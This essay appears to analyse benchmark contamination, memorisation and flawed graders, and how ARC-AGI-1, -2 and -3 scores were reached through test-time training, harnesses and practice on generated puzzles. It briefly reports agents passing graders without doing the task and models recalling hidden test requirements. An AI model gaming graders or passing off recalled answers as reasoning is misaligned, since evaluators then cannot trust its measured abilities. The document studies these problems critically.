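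A recently written test can still have answers that a model saw in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private genomics test built from published case reports. A model may have been trained on the reports and can recall the answers. A forecasting question fails in a similar way if the model's training data extends past the event to be predicted. Models with web access can also look up answers during the test, so even new questions need to be run on an isolated computer or followed by a check of what the model did.

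Developers can also practice for tests that use questions newer than a model's training data. Next year's AIME problems will be new, but they will resemble the decades of past problems that developers can train on. Each batch of questions also stops being new once a later model's training data extends past its publication date.

Open research problems avoid some of these difficulties because they have no known answer that could leak. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of harness that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. This is useful evidence about the limits of those agents, but open problems make a poor everyday benchmark because there are few of them and experts may need a long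 time to check a proposed solution.

### Marker strings

Some test makers put a unique string of random characters, often called a canary string, in every file that contains their questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any file that includes it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on marked files.

This works only if developers choose to run the search and delete what they find, and if everyone who copies the questions also copies the string. A forum post that quotes a single question will usually leave it out. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, carried such a string, but after training GPT-4, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data. It left the benchmark out of its reported results. OpenAI now recommends password-protecting published test files as well as strictly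 filtering training data for these strings.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has both protections, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 34.6% of its main set word for word, with the answers, without having any of those questions in its prompt. Three other companies' models reproduced none of them. The researchers then rescored all four models on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last, while two of the others lost less than 2 points. The new scores are deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the experiment shows that developers can keep most test questions out of their models.

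### Scoring the route as well as the answer

A correct final answer can come from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or memory. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) raises this problem for science benchmarks. Graders can respond by marking the working as well as the answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used an automatic judge to check every step. Leading models such as o1 scored under 10%, and some models scored up to 65.5 points lower than when only the answer counted. Progress since then has been fast, and by July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark whole proofs.

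On puzzles with a hidden rule, such as those in ARC-AGI, graders can ask for the rule and check whether it is the one the designer intended. This catches a solver that got the right answer from an accidental pattern. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and developers can train models to produce convincing explanations.

A model's written reasoning can also show that it remembers a test. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention this. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that during ordinary attempts, the model mentioned such hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge made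 these counts, and some cases may be innocent, since a model could have learned standard vocal ranges from harmony textbooks.

Test makers can also limit the money, time or number of attempts a system may use, or give higher scores to systems that need less. ARC-AGI-3, for example, gives higher scores to systems that take fewer actions. Such limits stop developers from getting a high score through an enormous search during the test, but they don't limit what developers spend on training beforehand, when most tuning happens. A system trained on a million similar puzzles will probably solve a new one very quickly.

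Readers also need to know how much effort went into getting the best out of a model, such as the number of attempts. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents that report or discuss evaluations, and found that only 13% reported this. The figure is rough because the coders often disagreed about how to apply the questions.

### Checking the questions and the grader

These safeguards work only if correct solutions pass and incorrect ones fail. OpenAI found that this was often untrue of SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before its release in 2024. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests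 required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a good solution with any other name would fail. Other problems had tests for features that their descriptions left out.

These faults made memorisation more valuable. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model that hadn't memorised the details failed them all, it could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have come from models remembering details they had no fair way of knowing. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of both the faults and the memorisation, and Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

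OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks, in which the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task's tests required a wrong answer because the benchmark's makers had copied them from a buggy version of the software. OpenAI later ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

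The top score on those tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution would pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. This makes the rapid rise to that score even harder to interpret, though it probably includes a good deal of real progress.

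Similar problems affect other tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that faults in tasks or scoring could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent could pass some graders without doing the task. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

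Audits can also raise scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts rechecked the questions and grading of several physics benchmarks. On one of these, the reported score was 32.29%, but GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 87% on the questions the experts kept. These may have been easier than the ones they removed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the reported score clearly made the model look much worse at physics than it was. People should check the grader equally carefully whether they use a score as evidence for AGI or against it.

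### Preparing for a whole type of task

An audited test with secret, recent questions and a strict cost limit may still consist of familiar types of puzzle. Angulo and colleagues classify leaks by the safeguard each one gets past. They say a private test set blocks only one of five kinds of leak, in which the questions themselves get into the training data. Another kind is practice on the same type of puzzle. To check for this, they recommend changing details such as names and numbers to see whether the score holds up, but a model that has practised on enough variants will still pass.

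Sculley and colleagues want evaluation tasks that are not too similar to anything the model has already encountered. This requires new kinds of tasks, which the ARC Prize Foundation tried to provide by making ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones. Such tasks are hard to design well, partly because test makers can't search the training data of most leading models and there is no agreed measure of how different two tasks are. A new type of task also stops being new once developers have seen it. And failure is not evidence of poor general ability if the task requires knowledge that the system had no chance to acquire.

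| Safeguard | Against memorised items | Against preparation for the whole type |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Works while they stay secret | Does not help |
| Contest-time tasks of a known type | Works if nothing leaks | Does not help |
| Generated variants | Works well | Exposes shallow practice, but developers can train on variants |
| Questions newer than the model | Works if the answers are new too | Does not help |
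| Marker strings | Works only if developers filter and copies keep the marker | Does not help |
| Marking the working | Can expose a recalled answer | Can expose a shortcut, but not sound methods learned by practice |
| Cost limits | Does not help | Limits search during the test, but not earlier training |
| Audits of questions and graders | Removes questions that only memory can answer | Does not help |
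| Tasks new in kind | Works | Works until developers learn the new type |

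## How were ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 solved?

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that practice on old puzzles would give little help with new ones, and the design worked for about five years. OpenAI's o3 solved ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and several systems solved ARC-AGI-2 during 2026. Contest entrants had to publish their code to win a prize, so outsiders know more about their methods than about those used on most other benchmarks.

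### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. Here is a very small puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty cell:

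```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
3 0 0      0 0 0      0 4 0      0 0 0      0 0 7      ? ? ?
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      2 0 0  ->  0 0 0      0 1 0  ->  ? ? ?
0 0 6      3 0 6      0 0 0      2 4 0      5 0 0      ? ? ?
```

In the first example, a green cell (3) drops to the bottom of the grid, where there is already a magenta one (6). The second example confirms that coloured cells fall straight down, so the answer has 5, 1 and 7 along the bottom row.

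Chollet and colleagues write that it should not be possible to prepare for any of the puzzles in advance. People designed each one around a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and three examples are too few for statistical learning that needs thousands. Solving the puzzles takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or of small whole numbers, and no language or factual knowledge. Children typically have core knowledge before age four.

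Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers were assigned to each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases, so the puzzles are easy only in the sense that someone can nearly always solve them.

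### Searching through hand-written steps

The first contest ran on Kaggle in 2020 and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It tried combinations of small hand-written grid operations, which might crop a grid to its largest object or reflect a shape, until one combination reproduced the puzzle's examples.

If such a library includes an operation that makes everything fall, the puzzle above takes one step. If not, the program has to build that effect from other operations, and the number of possible chains grows very fast with their length. With 100 operations, there are 100 million chains of four. Success therefore depends heavily on which operations a person included, and in Chollet's terms most of the skill comes from priors.

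This style remained dominant for another three years. Neural networks did much worse. No deep-learning entry scored above 1% in 2020, and the original GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation puzzles.

Search of this kind can also solve some of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a 2026 program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. They also adapted it to rediscover known differential equations from noisy data, so the method isn't limited to coloured grids.

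### Training during the test

In 2024 a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% on the private set with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. The team trained a language model to write output grids as text, then trained it again during the contest run on the examples of each hidden puzzle before it answered that puzzle (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*).

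A system can make many training exercises from a puzzle's two or three examples. It can hide the second grid of one example, treat the other examples as the demonstration, and practise producing the hidden grid. It can also rotate or reflect all the grids, or swap the colours, and the puzzle will still make sense. With eight orientations and 362,880 ways of rearranging nine colours, the two examples above would yield nearly six million exercises, of which a system needs only a small sample. After this training, the ARChitects' system produced several candidate answers and preferred those to which its model assigned a high probability in several orientations.

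This is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the model does learn something about a puzzle it has never seen. But people worked out how to make the exercises, and their method depends on grids that can be rotated or recoloured without changing the problem, which is true of few other tasks.

### o3 and the public training set

In December 2024, o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the organisers' $10,000 spending limit. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, the cost had fallen to about $12 per puzzle with GPT-5.2, largely because it ran fewer attempts in parallel.

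The organisers' announcement said that OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles, but had shared no further details. The organisers had not tested a version without this training. A blog post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argued that most of the score probably came from the training, since OpenAI would otherwise have published the untrained model's result too. Its author soon put "cheated" in quotation marks and apologised for the word, but kept the main complaint that other language models had taken the test without such practice, so their scores meant something different from o3's. o3 had also not decided to practise by itself; people had to set up the training, and they would have to do so again for every other skill of the same difficulty.

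Commenters replied that a public training set is meant for training, and that the contest programs before o3 had trained only on that set. OpenAI staff denied fine-tuning o3 for the test. The post's author thought this might only mean that OpenAI had not made a separate version of o3 for the test.

The commenters are right that 300 puzzles with 300 different rules cannot contain many of the hidden rules. But this doesn't settle how much the practice helped, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with other tests that practice on a type of question can raise scores a lot even if none of the questions recur. The public version of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles, but it was also a different model and used much less computation per puzzle, so the drop can't be attributed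 to the missing practice. A clean test would compare the same model trained with and without the 300 puzzles, but no one published that comparison.

### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and its puzzles often require applying several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two ordinary people had solved. The released version of o3 scored around 3% at the same setting.

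| Date | System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | Private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | Semi-private |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% | Private |

The company Poetiq published a harness that has a model propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle without the harness and 54% at $31 per puzzle with it. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement did not depend on one model. But ARC Prize (2025) describes the harnesses it had seen up to then as domain-specific. Such harnesses need a way to check answers, and every ARC puzzle provides one, because a proposed rule must reproduce the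 puzzle's examples.

The contest had a target of 85% on the private set. Its rules barred internet access during the test, which ruled out commercial models that run on their owners' servers (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Entrants had four modest graphics processors and twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed the target (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

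The contest result is better evidence than Deep Think's, though the scores are close. The organisers have sent the semi-private puzzles to commercial providers but kept the private ones to themselves, so nobody could have trained on the private puzzles. With 120 private puzzles, the standard error of a score of 91.25% is about 2.6 points, so the winner is fairly safely above 85%. But a secret set cannot rule out practice on thousands or millions of similar puzzles.

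### What is specific to the puzzles?

The 2025 winner relied heavily on such practice. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a small language model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on puzzles that other models had generated, and also used test-time training. NVIDIA explains that the final models therefore "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns" and could skip a full search for the rule. Other entrants did much the same. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system trained on more than 2.3 million generated puzzles, because the official set was too small to train a large model on.

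Training on more generated puzzles does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules. They kept a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others, and a puzzle only if none of twelve simple shortcuts solved it. Further training NVARC's released model on 1,920 real puzzle records raised its average from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the processors brought it to 33.06%. No version that also trained on generated puzzles did better than the one trained on real puzzles alone.

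One reason may be that the new puzzles did not look enough like the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the new puzzles' pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already been trained on millions of generated samples, so further training of this kind may have had little to add.

General reasoning models then overtook the specialised one. Nguyen and Trinh also entered Qwen3.8-27B, an open model not built for the contest. Without a time limit, it scores 42.4% on the semi-private puzzles at its highest effort setting. The difficult part was running it within the contest's twelve hours, which allow about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two. Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on 1,036 of its own successful solutions and rebuilt the procedure around it, so that it finished reasoning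 in time, made a long first attempt at every puzzle, and wrote a short program to check each answer against the examples. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of the new procedure.

Their best score, 56.67%, came from a larger open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much stronger system, built on the same model, that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, writing and testing programs. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware and trained a small helper model to speed it up. One of the final entries used a version trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single part explains the score.

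This approach is much less specific to the puzzles than a library of grid operations. Writing, running and fixing programs is ordinary programming work, and Frieder's agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. But the 30-point gap between two systems with the same starting model came from months of work by people who knew what kind of puzzle to expect. The model may also have been trained on similar puzzles, which outsiders can't rule out because they can't see its training data.

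### A colour code nobody supplied

The best evidence that commercial models have trained on ARC data comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. When the organisers tested it, they sent it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colours in ARC's own software. There is no general reason why 3 should be green. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is represented well enough in the model for it to recognise the test from the look of the grids.

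That conclusion is sound but modest. The colour code appears in public puzzle viewers, papers and discussions, so a model could learn it without practising any puzzles. Knowing the code also doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. Evaluators could learn more by shuffling the digits, or replacing them with letters, and checking whether the score falls. A model that reasons about the shapes should score almost the same.

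The organisers suspect that AI companies repeatedly generate puzzles like those in ARC, solve them and train models on them, which would affect scores more than a few puzzles picked up from web pages. Contest teams have openly trained on millions of generated puzzles, so a large company could easily do the same. The organisers can't measure the effect without access to the training data.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

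A solver can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In the puzzle at the start of this section, someone who looks only at the digits might write the largest number in each column on the bottom row and clear the rest. This fits both examples and gives the correct test answer, but the intended rule is that coloured cells fall. The mistake would show only if a column had two coloured cells, because they should stack and this method would keep just one.

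In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell made ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that guards against lucky rules of this kind. It includes many variations on each of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, so a solver that has only found a coincidence will fail on some of the variations. People did far better on it than GPT-4 or the best contest programs of the time.

By 2025 the best reasoning models matched people's accuracy on ConceptARC when they received the grids as text, so Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked them for the rule as well as the answer in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). The models' rules often relied on surface features and expressed the intended idea much less often than people's did. When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but a good share of their stated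 rules were right and they failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in text and understated it in images.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used, so the study can't show exactly how many answers came from shortcuts. It also predates the systems that solved ARC-AGI-2. Repeating it on contest entries would require new puzzles, because at least one entry, NVARC, included ConceptARC in its training material.

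### Very small networks

While some researchers trained large models on more and more data, others built small ones. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published in mid-2025, has 27 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with many billions for large language models. It scored about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its designers credited a brain-inspired structure in which one part works slowly and another works fast.

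*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis ARC Prize published in August 2025, found that replacing HRM's two-speed structure with an ordinary network of the same size hardly changed the score. Letting the model revise its answer several times made a large difference. The model learned mostly from the examples in the puzzles it was about to solve, and training on other puzzles added fairly little.

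Later work supports this. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a plain small network from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half and matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private set.

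These networks are strong evidence that a system can solve many ARC puzzles without a huge store of similar ones. They come much closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than NVARC or o3 did. But they can't do anything else, so they aren't general. A high ARC score doesn't show whether it came from very broad preparation or from very efficient learning in one narrow format.

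### The case that the progress was real

The organisers believe that models overfitted to their puzzles, but that they could do so only because the models had improved. Earlier language models could not solve new puzzles however many they had seen. Reasoning models can adapt to puzzles some distance from their training examples, so practice began to help. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that the newest language models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answer without a reasoning stage, although they should do well if having ARC data in the training text were enough. This is evidence against simple contamination but not against the suspected loop, because a company would use the loop to train the reasoning stage.

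Reasoning models' gains outside the ARC benchmarks are better evidence of progress. In 2025 these models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the world finals of a university programming contest. *ARC-AGI-3* links the same advance in reasoning to the commercial success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. It describes early notice of that advance as the main achievement of the first two benchmarks.

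The timing is consistent with a link between progress on ARC and progress in coding, and people paid for coding tools to help them code, not to solve coloured-grid puzzles. But puzzles, contest problems and code all have answers that a program can check, and developers were training models on all of them at once. Rising scores in each show that the training method works in several fields, but not that getting better at ARC made a model better at anything else. Only comparing the same model with and without ARC training could show that.

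In December 2025, a year before anyone won the main prize, ARC Prize wrote that getting current systems to 85% was mostly an engineering problem, but that learning as efficiently as people do still needed new scientific ideas. The organisers had therefore said in advance that they would not take a pass as a sign of AGI. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In March 2026, a month after Deep Think scored 84.6%, the organisers released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games on which the leading systems scored below 1%.

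## Does an ARC-AGI-3 score belong to the model or to the software around it?

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two harnesses differ mainly in how much the model can remember from one move to the next, so what the scores show about the model depends on whether that memory counts as part of the model.

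### The games

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid, in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what these do or how to win. In a public game called LS20, for example, the player has limited energy to carry a symbol past markers that rotate or recolour it until it matches a target. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

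ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both at half the length of two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. This is what the Foundation means when it writes that people can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person may not be able to finish all of them.

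### The score

A model's score depends on how many moves it makes. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of moves among the testers who finished it. If the model finishes the level in *a* moves, its level score is:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and running code cost nothing unless they change the game. Later levels count for more, so the score for a five-level game is:

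$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}$$

Suppose the baseline is 10 moves on every level, and an agent takes 10, 20 and 20 moves on the first three levels and then fails the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, followed by zeros, so it gets (1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0.25)/15 = 15% for the game. A cap also limits the game score to the weight of the levels finished, here 6/15 or 40%, so even a very fast agent could not have scored more than that. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (Five levels is a simplification, since the Foundation's own design rules require at least six.)

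The cap exists because a model that beats the human baseline can earn more than full marks on a level. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, applies the limit after squaring, which matches the text. The difference can be large for a model that is fast on some levels and slow on others. If it beats the baseline by 15% or more on the first four of five levels and takes twice the baseline on the last, it scores 96.5% by the printed formula and 85% by Banwait's.

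A score of 100% is also well above the average tester's score, which OpenAI estimates at 48% on the public games. One reason is that the baseline for each level excludes testers who failed to finish it, while a tester who gets stuck scores zero on all the remaining levels.

To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because finishing at that pace would earn only 4% on the level. But a model that runs out of moves also never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight, so the limit could lower a slow starter's score more than the Foundation suggests.

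### The rules at launch

The Foundation wanted its official leaderboard to show how models handle games that nobody had prepared them for, so it refused to publish scores on the public games, which developers can study, or scores from a harness built for the benchmark. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The only other information is that the game will carry out the last action in each reply and the model will see its reply again on the next turn.

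A preview contest in August 2025 gave some reason to worry about specialised systems. A small image network won it with 12.58% on three hidden games. The network had learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried as many of those as possible to find a solution. Seven months later, the best general models scored far less on the full benchmark.

The Foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses' performance on games their makers have seen does not carry over to new games.

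This conclusion is too strong. The researchers had access to only three games, and TR87 was not one of them, so the 97.1% was a success on a new game. The two results suggest that the harness helped with some new games but not others. They do support the Foundation's other conclusion, that with the right software the model could understand the games in the format it received.

### From 0.5% to 100%

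| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reported the standard-harness scores for the last three models in December. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The page lists the other two models' scores from the provider's harness, so the 97.7% presumably comes from the provider's harness too.

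GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its developers, because the model had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

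Other groups went further and built harnesses that organise how a model learns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have the model write its theory of a game as a program. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program against every move made so far and reports wrong predictions.
3. The model searches for a winning sequence inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
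4. The harness plays that sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Zeng and colleagues tested four combinations of model and reasoning effort on the public games. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and from 45.4% to 62.3% in Claude Code or Codex, the ordinary coding tools for these models. With Schema, they ranged from 86.1% to 99.2%. About half of the improvement came from software not built for ARC-AGI-3. The coding tools probably helped because they let a model keep notes and run code.

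NVIDIA's harness scored 100% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says this harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. But the 30.2% is an official score on hidden games, so the comparison changes the games as well as the software. Developers report results on the public games themselves, and the organisers normally don't verify them, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Some results may also leave out the moves a system needed to learn a game. *Kepler* (2026), which describes another harness, says its own scores come from replaying final solutions and are not comparable with official scores from a system's first encounter with a game.

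The Kaggle contest is a stricter test, since its games are hidden and entrants get one graphics processor for nine hours. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Software and further training made a large difference here too. Banwait scored 16.53% with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, while Frieder started from the same model and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's agents test their ideas in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system does not train on the test games, although Frieder adapted the model using records of earlier runs.

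### What the provider's harness preserves

By September the Foundation had dropped its plan to publish only results without a special harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory-management features.

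Suppose that on move 12 a model works out that stepping on a grey square opens a distant door. In the Standard harness, it has to write this down in its reply or lose it. With the adapter, the model still has the reasoning behind that move on move 13, including ideas it rejected. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter compresses it so the model can continue. The Foundation calls the stored reasoning "opaque" because outsiders can't read it.

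The adapter improved Astra's score much more than extra reasoning did:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Less reasoning per move made the runs more expensive, because the model needed more moves. TNW also reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the score must have another explanation. Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies or used the fuller record of the game. It may also have been so well trained for games like these that it hardly needed to reason.

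News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its launch coverage did. Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% is fairer, because both scores come from the Foundation's harness. Even these scores may not be fully comparable, because the harness may have changed between the tests. OpenAI says that in July the harness lost old messages as a game went on, whereas ARC Prize says the current Standard harness keeps the model's notes throughout a game. If the Foundation improved the harness, some of Astra's gain came from that improvement.

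### Is the memory part of the model?

OpenAI has a good case that the test harness should keep the model's reasoning. ChatGPT and Codex keep it and compress long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work this way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that are rare in normal use. People taking the test also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, and discarding only the AI's earlier thoughts doesn't fit that aim.

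Judging by its public description, the adapter isn't domain-specific overfitting either, because any developer can use its features for any task. The launch rules also allowed a model to use hidden tools on its provider's servers. If OpenAI had built the same memory into that hidden software, Astra might have scored close to 99.9% without a special harness. The Foundation expected the most general harness ideas to end up there.

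The input format may be a handicap as well as memory. Human testers see a coloured picture, but the official harness gives models a text version of the grid. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of LS20 in several forms. When the grid was given as 4,096 numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. It needed 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and 6 with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code. People need about 10. This was a single trial on one level, so the exact figures mean little, but the result casts doubt on the Foundation's view that the format doesn't hold models back.

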